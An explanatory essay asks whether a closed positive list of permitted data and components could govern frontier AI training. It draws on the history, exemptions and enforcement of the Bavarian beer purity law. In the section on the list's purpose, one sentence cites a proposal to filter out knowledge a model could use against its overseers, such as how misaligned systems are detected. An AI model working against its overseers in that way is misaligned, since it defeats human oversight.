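# The Reinheitsgebot as a model for a closed list of permitted data and components in frontier AI training

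## What is a closed positive list, and what would it cover in AI training?

The Reinheitsgebot, or "purity law", is a brewing rule that the Bavarian dukes Wilhelm IV and Ludwig X issued in 1516 as part of a general code of law. It allowed brewers to make beer only from barley, hops and water. Rupprecht, in *Purity Law, 1516*, traces similar town rules back to the early fourteenth century and finds no use of the word "Reinheitsgebot" before 1909. The Bavarian law has become the best-known example of a closed positive list, a rule that forbids every ingredient except those it names.

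The same kind of rule could in principle govern how companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers build these models from data, mostly text, and other components such as older models and software. A closed list would name the data and components they may use. A developer who used anything else would break the rule, however well the finished model behaved.

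### Ingredients and results

Japan used to regulate plastic food containers with a negative list, which allows every ingredient except those it names. When MHLW, the Japanese health ministry, proposed a reform, it pointed out that even a substance prohibited in other countries stayed legal in Japan until officials had drawn up a standard for it. Since June 2025 Japan has enforced a positive list, so manufacturers may use only approved substances. Food Packaging Forum's *Japan preparing food contact material regulation for June 2025 enforcement deadline* counts 21 types of polymer and 827 additives on it, so a closed list need not be as short as the Bavarian one.

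Both kinds of list are ingredient rules, meaning rules about what goes into a product, whatever comes out. A familiar ingredient rule is the American limit on lead in paint. According to CPSC, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the paint on a children's product may contain at most 90 parts per million of lead. Paint with 95 parts per million breaks the rule even if no child ever chews it. (The rule restricts one substance and leaves the manufacturer free with the rest, so it works as a negative list with a single entry.)

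A performance rule sets what the finished product must do, regardless of what goes into it. A bicycle helmet, for example, must pass an impact test, but its maker can choose the foam. CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* calls for testing at least eight helmets of each size. The laboratory chills two, heats two, soaks two and leaves two at room temperature, then straps each to a dummy head and drops it onto an anvil, from about two metres if the anvil is flat. The helmet fails if any sample records a peak acceleration above 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity).

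*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop at which officials from a dozen US agencies and academic researchers discussed when performance rules and design rules each work. Several participants preferred performance rules in the vast majority of cases, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply and the rules can accommodate new technology. The participants conceded that hardly any empirical work supports this preference. Their main reservation was about rare disasters, because an inspector can continuously measure what leaves a smokestack but can only predict how a reactor would behave in an accident that has never happened. Prescribing a design might be better where the risk is high and engineers already have one that works.

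For frontier AI the risk may well be high, and testers have to predict how a model would act in situations they cannot stage. Both points favour an ingredient rule. But such a rule needs a design that is known to work, and no developer has shown that a particular set of ingredients reliably yields a safe model. The workshop also discussed a compromise, the equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the prescribed design if it can demonstrate comparable performance by other means. Such a clause would suit a fast-moving technology, but the list would no longer be closed, because firms could use ingredients that are not on it.

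### The burden of proof

The two kinds of list differ most in who must supply the evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that under ordinary European product law, consumers and their associations must usually show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions and need approval before sale. The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle described this as a reversal of the burden of proof. The law treats such a substance as hazardous until the businesses that want to use it do the scientific work to prove otherwise. While the health risk is too uncertain to evaluate, the legislator may authorise the substance only for tests.

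A positive list therefore forbids whatever nobody has thought of yet. The inventor of a new substance has to study it and get it approved before it can be used, whereas under a negative list it is legal until the regulator finds out about it, studies it and acts. Regulators who keep a positive list don't need to foresee every danger, only to judge correctly the things they allow. The drawback is that harmless and useful novelties have to wait too, and some are never considered because nobody with money stands to gain from them. A chemical company will pay for studies of its own additive, but it is harder to see who would pay to make the case for a defunct gardening forum, apart from a developer who wants to train on it.

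The Commission recommended deciding on this reversal case by case, not adopting it as a general principle. It had in mind substances that look hazardous from the outset or become hazardous above a certain dose. Few web pages would fit that description individually, so a defender of a closed list for AI would have to argue that the hazard lies in the collection as a whole, which is so large that no one has read all of it.

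A list that is closed to manufacturers can still change. Food Packaging Forum's *Japan publishes English FAQ on positive list* (2025) reports that Japan's consumer agency has published a draft procedure for adding substances and reassessing approved ones. How burdensome a closed list is in practice depends heavily on how fast such a procedure runs.

### What goes into a model, stage by stage

Most training data enters in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers count this text in tokens, each usually a short word or part of one. The corpus for A.X K2, a Korean model, had about 8.2 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists its contents as web text, code, scientific and technical material, reasoning, books and synthetic data, which an AI model has produced.

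A closed list of those six categories would be short, but it would forbid almost nothing. "Web text", for example, includes a chemistry lecture, a leaked password file and a soup recipe. Broad categories work better for beer because one sack of barley is much like another, and a brewer who knows that a sack holds barley knows most of what matters about it. To restrict training data meaningfully, a list would have to name specific sources, licences or documents, and would probably have far more entries than Japan's.

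Some pretraining data is no longer written by people. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from pull requests (proposed changes to software). For each one, the developers built a working environment, extracted a description of the task and generated tests. They then had small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, attempt the task as agents, using software tools over many steps. After filtering, 1.1 million records of these attempts remained. They averaged about 91,000 tokens each, for a total of more than 100 billion, and other sources brought the total to 134 billion. The developers call such records a "first-class data source for pre-training". A closed list drawn up before this technique existed would have ruled it out.

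Training may include other stages between pretraining and the later ones. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists a "mid-training" stage and one that extends the length of text the model can handle, and data can enter at both.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, usually starting with worked examples that each pair a request with a good response. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports filtering its examples for correctness, choosing the mixture through trial evaluations, and removing anything that overlapped with the benchmarks used later. People have written many such examples, though developers often keep the amounts secret. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) collects what developers of older models disclosed. Meta tuned Llama 2 on an unstated number of human annotations, and OpenAI's Codex learned from about 50,000 programming problems with tests attached. Vicuna was tuned on some 70,000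 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so much of its example text came from another company's model.

Developers may also show the model pairs of answers, one better and one worse. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software receives a reward signal for how well each attempt went. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model trained to imitate such ratings, or from a program. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) covers rewards that come from a program. Its practice environments are small, self-contained computing tasks, and the reward depends on whether the model's work passes tests. To obtain 100 verified environments, the methods it compares built between 194 and 210 candidates and used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens. The rejected material never reached the model. A list that named only texts would miss this stage almost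 completely, because the model learns here from a task, a scoring rule and its own attempts.

Developers also use existing models to train new ones. Sometimes the new model, the student, learns from the outputs of existing models, its teachers. Instella-MoE's training ends with a step that uses several teachers at once. In other cases the developer starts from an existing model's weights, the numbers that a finished model consists of, and trains them further. OpenAI built Codex on the weights of GPT-3, so Codex inherited whatever GPT-3 had absorbed from its filtered copy of the web. The *Envs-FORGE* experiments also train an existing model, Qwen 3.5. A label can easily omit what went into the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reproduces instructions for people cataloguing how developers trained their models. For a derived model, the instructions ask only for the methods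 used in the derivation, not for the original's pretraining. That is sensible for a catalogue, but the same rule in a closed list would allow forbidden ingredients that were used to train the original model.

Finally, the list could cover software. A.X K2's developers used a model that reads page images to recover text from PDFs, and other models to score documents for quality. *Envs-FORGE* used a program called vLLM to run its models' attempts. These tools mostly leave no text of their own in the product, but they determine what the model is trained on, so a rule about "components" would have to state whether it covers them.

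### What the list would be for

The brewing rule is easier to state than its purpose, and the same would be true of a closed list for AI training. People have restricted training data for several purposes, and evidence that a restriction serves one of them does little to show whether it serves the others.

One aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy above random guessing fell by 33% on a test of harmful capabilities, while useful abilities held up. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering for biological risks with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms followed by a classifier. This process covered over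 400 million documents and required less than 1% more computation. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes also removing knowledge that a model could use against its overseers, such as how its own internals work and how researchers try to detect a misaligned system. The relevant evidence for this aim is what the model can and cannot do.

Shaping a model's behaviour differs from limiting its knowledge, because a model may know about a crime and still decline to help with it. *Safety Pretraining* combines filtering with two kinds of synthetic data: unsafe web pages rewritten as safer narratives, and text generated to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. A list that banned synthetic data would make it harder to shape behaviour this way.

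Copyright and privacy rules depend on whether the developer had a right to the text, regardless of whether the text is harmful. An openly licensed virology textbook might pass a copyright list and fail one meant to keep out dangerous knowledge, and a newspaper's gardening column might do the reverse. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an open model, spans 1,811 languages and excludes every website that had opted out of popular AI crawlers as of January 2025, personally identifiable information, and code without a permissive licence. Testing the finished model does not settle whether a developer complied with such rules. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that a model can reflect patterns from a work without reproducing it, so the owner can hardly tell whether a developer used it.

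A list might also aim only at traceability, by requiring developers to record where each piece of data or component came from and what they did to it. At present they often publish little of this. OpenAI described GPT-4's pretraining data as licensed, created and publicly available sources, with no breakdown, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* notes that most open-weight releases leave their data undisclosed or only partly documented. A list could improve on this without making any model safer. It would be judged by whether the record is complete and whether an outsider can check it.

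### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to govern AI training by a closed positive list, and the idea exists only as an analogy with food law. The methods that researchers propose and developers use nearly always start with whatever data has been collected and remove things from it. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes blocklists of harmful websites as an efficient initial safeguard, but warns that they can accidentally discard a lot of good data. The *Apertus* rule for code has the form of a positive list, since it admits code by its licence, but one team chose that rule for itself, and the same team used exclusion for web pages.

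Kyrychenko and colleagues propose several layers of filtering, rather than a closed list, to prevent copyright infringement before training begins. They reason partly that clearing rights for billions of pieces of text is practically impossible. A closed list that admitted only copyright-cleared material would face the same difficulty.

Two proposals come closer in spirit. *Building safer AI from the ground up* suggests that existing language models could assess, filter and revise pretraining data according to principles the user writes. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2025) proposes repeating the curation until it settles on a corpus approved by the model trained on that corpus. People could audit the corpus even though they cannot read the model's internals, and a regulator could presumably adopt it as a list. The argument is theoretical so far, and Young asks researchers with the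 means to pretrain models to try the method.

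## What did the beer law permit, and how did the list change?

Most of the 1516 rule is about money. According to Rupprecht, the dukes first capped the price of a Maß (roughly a litre) of beer at one Munich penny in winter and two in summer. They then required brewers in towns, markets and the countryside to use only barley, hops and water. Beervana's *The Complex, 500-Year-Old Story of Reinheitsgebot* (2016), a beer writer's history of the law, counts about 320 words in the translated text, 27 of them about ingredients. A later clause let innkeepers who resold small quantities add one heller, or half a penny, to the price. The dukes also reserved the right to impose restrictions if grain ran short.

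### The missing yeast

The list omits yeast, although beer will not ferment without it. Brewers' guilds had ways of preserving, drying and adding yeast as early as the 1400s, as Origins' *Keeping Beer “Pure”* (2016) points out. This contradicts the popular explanation that nobody knew about yeast before Louis Pasteur's research in the 1850s. Rupprecht also finds yeast named in a London brewing rule of 1484 and in the 1489 brewers' oath of Bamberg, a town in Franconia.

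Matthias Trum, who owns a brewery in Bamberg and studied history alongside brewing, gives Beervana a better explanation. A brewer put yeast into the vat and took more of it out at the end. A specialist called the hefener pressed the remaining beer from this sediment, sold that beer cheaply to the poor and added the yeast to the next batch. On this reading an ingredient was something that stayed in the beer. (German brewers later justified a clarifying agent in the same way, because filtration removes it.)

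Trum's account fits how brewers worked, but it is a modern reconstruction. Bamberg's rule listed yeast even though its brewers presumably harvested theirs too. Perhaps the drafters of 1516 didn't think the point needed settling. Either way, the omission did little harm, because every brewer knew what the rule meant. AI developers have no comparable customs for deciding whether a list covers the models that score and select training texts.

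### Why barley, hops and water?

Towns and princes had long heard complaints about undrinkable beer, and Rupprecht puts consumer protection first among the motives. The three ingredients also had practical advantages. Growers could grow hops anywhere under controlled conditions, and hops killed germs, so the beer kept longer. Barley was tasty, robust and fairly cheap. The price cap gave the dukes another reason to control quality, since a brewer who cannot raise prices is tempted to use cheaper materials.

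The usual explanation for excluding wheat, which nobody considered dangerous, is that officials wanted to keep wheat and rye for the bakers. *Keeping Beer “Pure”* adds that a growing taste for pale wheat beer had been pushing up the price of bread. This motive is plausible for 1516, but the rulers soon set it aside when they saw how much wheat beer could earn.

Tax is a weaker explanation. Towns and princes wanted revenue from a drink that sold well, but the duchy's own excise on beer came decades after the rule (Rupprecht's article dates it to 1543 in one place and 1572 in another). Revenue therefore explains the older town ordinances better than the ducal one.

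The towns also wanted to strengthen their own brewers against the breweries that aristocrats were opening in the countryside. The historian Karin Hackel-Stehr, whom Rupprecht cites, attributes the ingredient clause to the towns' initiative at the Landtag, the assembly where the dukes met the clergy, nobility and towns. Munich's brewers had worked under the same three-ingredient rule since 1487, and extending it to the whole duchy bound their rural rivals too.

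These motives are compatible, and the law devotes so much text to prices that affordable beer seems to have mattered at least as much as pure beer. Having mixed motives made later changes harder to judge. Adding coriander, for instance, may have affected the beer's quality but not the bread supply, while adding wheat affected the bread supply but perhaps not the quality.

### Spices for everyone, wheat for a few

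Brewers won their first concession in 1520, when a revised code, passed after they protested, allowed the price of beer to change each year with the price of grain. The ingredient clause did not change until 1551, when a ducal decree permitted coriander and laurel but prohibited other substances as dangerous.

Two years later the duke's councillors proposed adding herbs and spices to save hops and barley. The estates, the groups represented at the Landtag, objected that quality would suffer, and they prevailed. The pressure to loosen the list came from the government that was supposed to uphold it. The same pressure could arise in AI if permitted text ran short.

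In 1616 Duke Maximilian I renewed the rule and set penalties for adding certain herbs and seeds, naming some of them. A closed list already forbids any herb it omits, so his officials may have named some because they doubted that brewers treated the list as closed. Maximilian also allowed salt, juniper and caraway in moderation. The state ordinance of 1658 again mentioned only water, barley and hops.

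The exception for wheat was much more important commercially. Wheat beer had emerged in the late fifteenth century, and the list ruled it out. But the Degenberg family received a ducal privilege to brew it in 1548, and the Schwarzenberg family received another in 1586. When the Degenbergs died out in 1602, Maximilian took over the monopoly and built it into a profitable state enterprise. When he renewed the barley rule in 1616, he had been selling wheat beer for over a decade.

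Speaking for private brewers at the law's 500th anniversary, Ilgenfritz (2016) conceded in *Pressekonferenz Festival „500 Jahre Bayerisches Reinheitsgebot“* that the ban on wheat applied only to ordinary brewers, while the rulers' breweries earned good money from their monopoly.

### One list becomes two

The neighbouring territories of Palatinate-Neuburg and the Upper Palatinate adopted identical rules in 1533, but northern Germany had no such rules. *Entanglements of Scale* (Terrell, 2023) describes Gose, a beer from Goslar with coriander and salt, and a beer from Zerbst with rosemary. Other northern brewers used rye, herbs, spices and fruit.

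In the nineteenth century Bavaria, by then a kingdom, put the rule into modern statutes. In 1861 a Landtag resolution limited brewers to barley malt (barley that has been sprouted and dried) and hops for brown beer, the ordinary bottom-fermented kind. The Malt Excise Act of 1868 banned malt substitutes and again required barley malt for brown beer. Lawmakers mainly wanted to secure tax revenue, but in the debates before 1868 they also worried about substitutes that advances in chemistry had made possible. Rupprecht sees this as the start of the idea that the rule protected something characteristically Bavarian.

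Accounts differ on what happened to the beer law at German unification in 1871. In a common version, Bavaria insisted on its beer law for all of Germany as a condition of joining the Empire. *Keeping Beer “Pure”* likewise places the decree in the new nation's tax code that year. In Rupprecht's account, Bavaria obtained only the right to keep its own malt or beer tax, so the 1868 Act continued to apply there. Rupprecht's account fits better with later events, because the imperial law of 1873 restricted no ingredients and the Library of Congress (2016) also dates the first list for all of Germany to 1906.

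The 1906 Act set separate rules for beer made with bottom-fermenting yeast, which produces lager, and beer made with top-fermenting yeast, which produces ales and wheat beer. It allowed only barley malt, hops, yeast and water in lager. In top-fermented beer it also allowed malt from other grains, several kinds of sugar, and colourings made from sugar. Both lists included yeast, which the 1516 list had omitted.

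The looser list for top-fermented beer covered a shrinking part of the market. According to Terrell, top-fermented beer fell from almost 43% of northern German production in 1873 to barely 11% in 1911. The list also left out the herbs and fruit that defined many northern styles, and Terrell calls the Act a near death sentence for those styles. About 600 brewers in and around Berlin had come to rely on saccharin to make a sweet and sour brown beer. Just before the First World War, they petitioned the Reichstag for looser rules but failed, and the style almost disappeared.

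Bavaria and other southern states kept the stricter rule for all beer. Bavaria's law of 1910 allowed only malt, hops, yeast and water. When Bavaria joined the northern beer tax area in 1919, under a 1918 Act, it secured an exception that preserved this rule for both kinds of beer and extended it to home brewers. According to Beervana, Bavaria joined the Weimar Republic itself only on condition that its beer law came with it. Rupprecht's account is again narrower, since it concerns only a tax area. In 1924 Bavaria expressly banned sugar and sweeteners.

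The national lists were less stable. During the First World War the Reichstag relaxed them because materials were scarce, and it kept allowing extra ingredients, including rice and maize, well into the 1920s. From 1938 the Nazi government tried to get brewers to use sugar so that more grain would go into bread. Northern brewers readily agreed, but southern brewers resisted. In East Germany, sugar and unmalted grain sometimes made up as much as 65% of the mix.

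West Germany went back to the 1906 arrangement in a Beer Tax Act that Rupprecht dates to 1952 and Terrell to 1950. A new tax law took effect in 1993 and left the ingredient rules in a separate statute, the Provisional Beer Act. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (1987), the judgment that opened the German market to foreign beer, summarises the national lists as they then stood. With the Bavarian exception, the scheme looks like this:

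| | Bottom-fermented beer | Top-fermented beer |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Germany | Barley malt, hops, yeast, water | The same, plus other malts, specified sugars and colourings made from them |
| Bavaria | Barley malt, hops, yeast, water | Malt, including wheat malt, hops, yeast, water |

The looser list still excludes coriander and salt, so a brewer who wants to use them needs an exemption. Beervana nonetheless describes an ale with wheat malt, coriander and salt as compliant.

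### How much definition four ingredients need

The Act lists its ingredients in a few words, and a separate regulation, the *Verordnung zur Durchführung des Vorläufigen Biergesetzes* (1931), defines them. The German justice ministry publishes the regulation as last amended in 2000.

Malt can be whole or crushed, husked or unhusked, dry or moist, and kilned, unkilned or roasted. Top-fermented beer may contain malt from grains other than barley, but for this purpose the law does not count rice, maize or a sorghum called dari as grain, although botanically they are. The drafters evidently wanted to keep out certain cheap materials, and they did so by narrowing the definition of "grain" instead of adding a prohibition.

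Water means any natural water that is harmless to health, plus water treated according to the current food rules for drinking or brewing. The definition therefore changes when those rules do. Cane, beet or invert sugar counts as technically pure if sugar makes up at least 99.5% of its dry weight. Brewers may dissolve it in water first.

Other provisions cover acidity and colour. Brewers often want a slightly more acidic mash (the mixture of malt and water), and in most countries they add food-grade acid. German brewers may not, but the regulation lets them add lactic acid bacteria that occur naturally on malt, even if they have multiplied the bacteria first. Both methods make the finished beer more acidic, but Beervana quotes Alan Taylor, a brewer trained in Berlin, who finds the bacteria roundabout and would prefer pure, consistent acid. Similarly, brewers can adjust colour with a special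 colouring beer if it is made from barley malt, hops, bottom-fermenting yeast and water and has been fermented.

With two lists, someone had to enforce the distinction between them. Sugar may go only into beer started with pure top-fermenting yeast. An authority can permit a little bottom-fermenting yeast to help such beer clear, but no more than 0.1% of the wort (the unfermented liquid) and no more than half the amount of top-fermenting yeast. If the beer finishes fermenting at the brewery, the brewer must wait until it has stopped throwing off yeast and a fine white foam shows that the main fermentation is over.

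If a brewer has made top-fermented beer with sugar or with malt other than barley malt, another provision bars the residues from bottom-fermented beer. Otherwise, an ingredient banned from bottom-fermented beer could enter it through the top-fermented kind. AI models derived from other models raise the same problem.

The regulation also defines the preparation of beer as broadly as possible, from the brewery through the wholesaler and the innkeeper until the customer receives the drink. The brewing rules thus specify materials, amounts, timing and the stages of production they cover, even though beer has four basic ingredients and brewers largely agreed on how to make it. Terms such as "web text" or "code" in a list of permitted training data would need at least as much definition, and developers have had far less time to agree on what they mean.

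### Exemptions

Outside Bavaria, brewers can apply to make a "special beer" with ingredients that are not on the list. *Besondere Biere* (Stadt Brandenburg an der Havel, 2017), a leaflet from the town's food inspectors, explains that the extra ingredients may not replace malt or hops, and that the drink must still be beer in its overall character. It should have the colour of beer, smell and taste somewhat of beer, and have a proper head of foam. These are tests of the finished product, so the exemption adds a small performance rule to an ingredient rule. According to the leaflet, home brewers need no exemption for beer they make for their own households, except in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg.

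Local authorities apply the exemption unevenly. Schneider (2017), then president of the Bavarian brewers' association, complained in *Statement des Präsidenten des Bayerischen Brauerbundes e. V.* that North Rhine-Westphalia read the clause narrowly and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern broadly. He also understood why people found it odd that shops in Bavaria may sell a special beer from elsewhere in Germany but a Bavarian brewery may not make one. According to Craft Beer & Brewing, German brewers may also depart from the list for beer they export, except in Bavaria.

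### Five unchanged centuries?

At the end of the 1940s, Bavarian brewers jointly paid for a poster of the 1516 decree that declared it "unchanged in application to this day". By then the list had gained and lost spices, added yeast, replaced barley with malt and allowed wheat. The brewers' association said the poster filled an "absence", because nobody had ever promoted the decree to the public. Terrell argues that brewers promoted it then to protect their markets, first against sugared beer from other parts of West Germany and later against beer from the rest of Western Europe.

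Even the name "Reinheitsgebot" is recent. Officials and brewers used to speak of a "surrogate ban". The earliest use Rupprecht found is from 1909, by Joseph Rheinboldt, an Imperial Treasury official, in a Reichstag dispute about whether a brewing process was legal. *Keeping Beer "Pure"* credits a member of the Bavarian parliament in 1918. Terrell reports that historical commentators have also favoured that year, while some brewers claimed a mid-nineteenth-century origin. If the 1909 record is sound, the name was in use before 1918.

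The campaign for the law succeeded. In a Forsa poll of September 2016, which Schneider cites, 90% of Germans knew of the law and 83% wanted to keep it. Politicians still repeat a version of the old claim. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *„Bayerisches Bier ist einmalig und authentisch“* (2023), the Bavarian food minister, Michaela Kaniber, called the law the world's oldest food regulation still in force. Ilgenfritz was more careful, and told the anniversary press conference that times had changed and the law had adapted.

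The claim has some basis. The 1516 decree strictly limited most Bavarian brewers, as Terrell accepts, and Bavarian law still confines beer to a few named materials. The practice of keeping a very short list survived, but the contents changed repeatedly, and the privileged few could brew outside it. The law therefore gives little support to the idea that a legislator can write a closed list once and leave it alone, even for a product that changes as slowly as beer.

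Brewers have asked for changes. In late 2015 Bavarian brewers voted for a revision that would allow other natural ingredients. Schneider later called on the federal parliament to replace the Provisional Beer Act with uniform national rules that would take account of international styles and gluten-free beer. He feared that the law would otherwise lose its standing in disputes over small amounts of beer made with fruit, spices or herbs.

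In the most recent effort, the German brewers' association registered a lobbying project in June 2025, which the Deutscher Bundestag's *Austausch zum Bierrecht unter Berücksichtigung europarechtlicher Aspekte* (2025) lists as active until mid-July. The project concerned how authorities apply the beer law, questions of European law, and possible adjustments to simplify enforcement. The entry mentions no ingredient to add or remove. The association still uses the law in its advertising, now also for alcohol-free beer. Deutscher Brauer-Bund's *Alkoholfreie Biere klettern auf 10 Prozent* (2026) reports that alcohol-free beers and beer mixes passed 10% of retail beer revenue in 2025, and stresses that German breweries make their alcohol-free beers according to the Reinheitsgebot too.

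## How was the beer law enforced, and how did brewers get round it?

The 1516 ordinance set a penalty but appointed nobody to look for offenders. Under the penalty clause, reprinted in *Bier, Wissenschaft und Wirtschaft in Deutschland 1800-1914* (Teich, 2000), the local court was to confiscate the barrel, without exception, whenever a brewer knowingly broke the rule. This punishment was mild, since a brewer who saved a tenth of a barrel's value by using cheaper materials came out ahead as long as the court seized fewer than one barrel in ten.

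Rupprecht points out that the older town laws had always included some form of quality control, and Munich set up a beer inspection commission in 1491. In 1516 the dukes extended Munich's three-ingredient rule to the whole duchy without extending its inspection system. The duchy first regulated beer inspection in 1530, and every later state ordinance included inspection rules.

The authorities sometimes controlled the equipment. Brewers could make brown beer only between Michaelmas (29 September) and St George's Day (23 April), because beer fermented in cool weather kept better. An order of 1606 required local authorities to seal brewers' kettles to prevent secret summer brewing. Anyone could see whether a seal was broken, but sealing the kettles in summer didn't help the authorities check what brewers put in them in winter.

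The inspectors seem to have judged mainly the beer itself. Teich describes the inspection as a test of quality, and the most theatrical punishment, for serving undrinkable beer, was to knock the bottoms out of the barrels in public and let the beer run into the alleys. In practice, the ingredient rule relied partly on something like a performance rule. A taster could easily notice sour or watery beer, but would have had more trouble detecting a little oat malt.

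Rupprecht mentions countless complaints about bad and harmful beer in the early modern period, and takes them as proof that inspection was necessary despite the purity law. They are weaker evidence about whether brewers kept to the list, because beer made only from barley, hops and water can still go sour, and a forbidden herb might even improve it. The complaints do show that the list did not guarantee good beer. In the eighteenth century, authorities in many southern German territories were still ordering that beer be good, healthy and reasonably priced. Maximilian I's 1616 ban on specific herbs is better evidence of evasion, since rulers seldom ban an ingredient by name unless brewers are using it.

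### Taxing the malt

In May 1799 the Bavarian government offered a prize of 100 ducats for answers to three questions about beer, including how to recognise its quality without tasting it. None of the 31 entrants gave satisfactory answers. That December the government tried test brews instead, but the experts disagreed widely about the results, so officials could still measure malt but not the quality of the beer.

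Bavaria taxed malt only loosely from 1605 to 1806. The brewers of each town or village estimated their combined malt use, and each paid a share of the total. Under the new tax of 1806, a brewer paid 2 gulden 42 kreuzer for every Schäffel (about 220 litres) of malt, and by 1811 the rate had risen to 5 gulden. According to Teich, this tax supplied an average of 14.8% of the state budget in the 50 years after 1819.

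The malt tax gave the state a strong financial reason to enforce the list, because a brewer who replaced malt with something cheaper now cheated the treasury as well as the drinker. The tax also made cheating more tempting. From 1876 a brewer saved 4 marks in tax on every hectolitre of malt he replaced, and from late 1879 he saved 6.

A price regulation of 1811 also limited how much beer a brewer could make from a given amount of malt. Five Schäffel of dry malt could yield about 2,390 litres of winter beer or 2,050 litres of summer beer, so he could not add water to make more. Each innkeeper had to choose a brewer at Michaelmas and stay with him for the brewing year, unless the authorities had punished either of them over weak or adulterated beer. An innkeeper who wanted to change supplier therefore had a reason to report a bad brewer.

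The same regulation prescribed 15 Bavarian pounds (8.4 kg) of Bavarian hops for that quantity of winter beer and 25 pounds of Bohemian hops for the summer beer. Teich finds that brewers did not follow these requirements. When hops were expensive, some used old ones and freshened the colour with sulphur. Even the respected Spaten brewery in Munich used hardly any Bohemian hops. Perhaps officials paid less attention to hops because the tax fell only on malt.

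Bavaria's criminal code of 1861 set a much harsher penalty than the confiscation of 1516. Anyone who added foreign and hazardous substances to food or drink faced up to two years in prison. But courts could only punish offences that someone had discovered, and the tax gave officials a regular reason to look for them.

### The northern way

Northern German brewers could use sugar, starch, rice and other substitutes for malt if they paid tax on them. Under an imperial law of 1872, rates ranged from 2 marks per Zentner (50 kg) for crushed malt to 4 marks for some of the substitutes. Officials therefore had to find out what each brewer used and how much. The Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, issued instructions for doing this in its *Bestimmungen zur Ausführung des Gesetzes wegen Erhebung der Brausteuer*.

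Before starting work, a brewer submitted a list of his rooms and vessels and stated where he would weigh and store his materials. Officials numbered the vessels and measured the important ones. A brewer who wanted to use substitutes had to declare which ones, in what form and at what stage of brewing. He had to keep sugar and syrup in a separate store, placed so that an official in the brewhouse would almost certainly see anyone carrying some across, and record what entered and left it. At least twice a year an official weighed the stock. If it was more than 2% short, the brewer paid tax on the missing amount, and a discrepancy of more than 10% led to a fraud investigation.

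Brewers announced each mash in advance in a tax book, which they otherwise kept at the brewery. An official was to arrive at the announced hour, see the materials weighed and mashed, and watch the workers until it was too late to add anything profitably. If several breweries announced the same hour, he was generally to watch one properly rather than rush between them. At the others he was to measure how much beer came out, and a large enough deviation from the announced amount could lead to prosecution. Officials also made surprise visits, and they could search the premises if they suspected a brewer of using undeclared substitutes, for instance because they had heard about deliveries.

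Officials may not always have done all this, since the instructions allow for mashes that nobody had time to watch. The method also depended on a heavy material going into one vessel at a known hour, which is hardly true of training data.

Enforcement through taxation also had gaps. Brewers often improved the taste of beer with purified glycerine, then called "Saccharin" (not the later sweetener). The Bundesrat ruled that glycerine was not a malt substitute, because it came from animal fat and did not turn into alcohol. Quassia, a bitter wood that could replace hops, was not a malt substitute either. Officials collecting a tax on fermentable material therefore had no reason to pursue brewers for using these ingredients. Taxation works well for enforcing a list only where the forbidden ingredient replaces a taxed one.

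When the northern states adopted ingredient lists in 1906, they already had officials who were used to checking brewers' materials. The 1909 brewing tax rules included model forms for a sugar book, a mashing book and a milling book, and guidance on telling top-fermented beer from bottom-fermented beer. The sugar book presumably now served two purposes, since sugar was taxable in one kind of beer and illegal in the other.

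Bavarian officials had to know whether a brewer used sugar at all, while officials in the north had to know how much. The Bavarian rule was easier to check, because a sack of sugar beside the mash tun was suspicious in itself. This is a practical advantage of a closed list, although the advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

### From adulteration to legal detours

Adulteration continued in Bavaria despite the tax and the threat of prison. Rupprecht reports that in 1884 the Imperial Court of Justice in Leipzig fully supported the Bavarian law in several judgments on beer adulteration scandals. A national court was therefore willing to uphold a rule that most of the country did not share. Rupprecht covers the cases in one sentence, without naming the brewers or the substances, so they don't establish how common adulteration was. The malt tax had risen by half five years before these judgments,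 which may have encouraged brewers to use substitutes, but Rupprecht does not make this connection.

Some brewers adulterate their beer and hope nobody notices, while others have found ways to get much the same effect as a forbidden ingredient without breaking the rule.

Brewers can get round the law by adding a substance and then removing it. PVPP, for example, is a synthetic powder that binds substances that would make beer cloudy. Alan Taylor, a Berlin-trained brewer interviewed by Beervana, mentions a dose of about 50 grams per hectolitre and says tests found that filtration removed all of it. The modern law, reprinted in Universität Jena's law newsletter *Der Grüne Bote* (2005), explicitly permits such clarifying agents if they work mechanically or by adsorption (binding substances to their surface). The brewer must remove them again, apart from unavoidable traces that do not affect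 health, smell or taste.

The rule is sensible, but it applies only to what the agent leaves in the beer. PVPP still changes the beer, because removing it also removes other substances.

Brewers can also use a permitted material in place of a forbidden one. They may not add acid, but they can use acidified malt and the lactic acid bacteria that the regulation allows. In most countries, brewers add carbon dioxide to the beer before packaging, but Jürgen Knöller, a Bavarian-born brewer who also spoke to Beervana, says that the purity law does not allow this. German breweries that follow the law instead capture and use the gas from fermentation.

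Bought gas and captured gas are both carbon dioxide and differ only in where they came from. According to Beervana, German brewers who move abroad often give up the more elaborate of these practices, which suggests that they followed them mainly because of the law and didn't think the beer depended on them. A rule based on a substance's origin makes an inspector's work harder, because he has to know how the brewer obtained the substance as well as whether it is there.

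The law draws such a line explicitly for hops. Brewers may use hop powder or hop extract instead of whole hops, but the powder or extract must come entirely from hops. Without that condition, a manufacturer could sell almost any bitter liquid as a form of hops. Brewers may add extract only before or while the wort is boiled.

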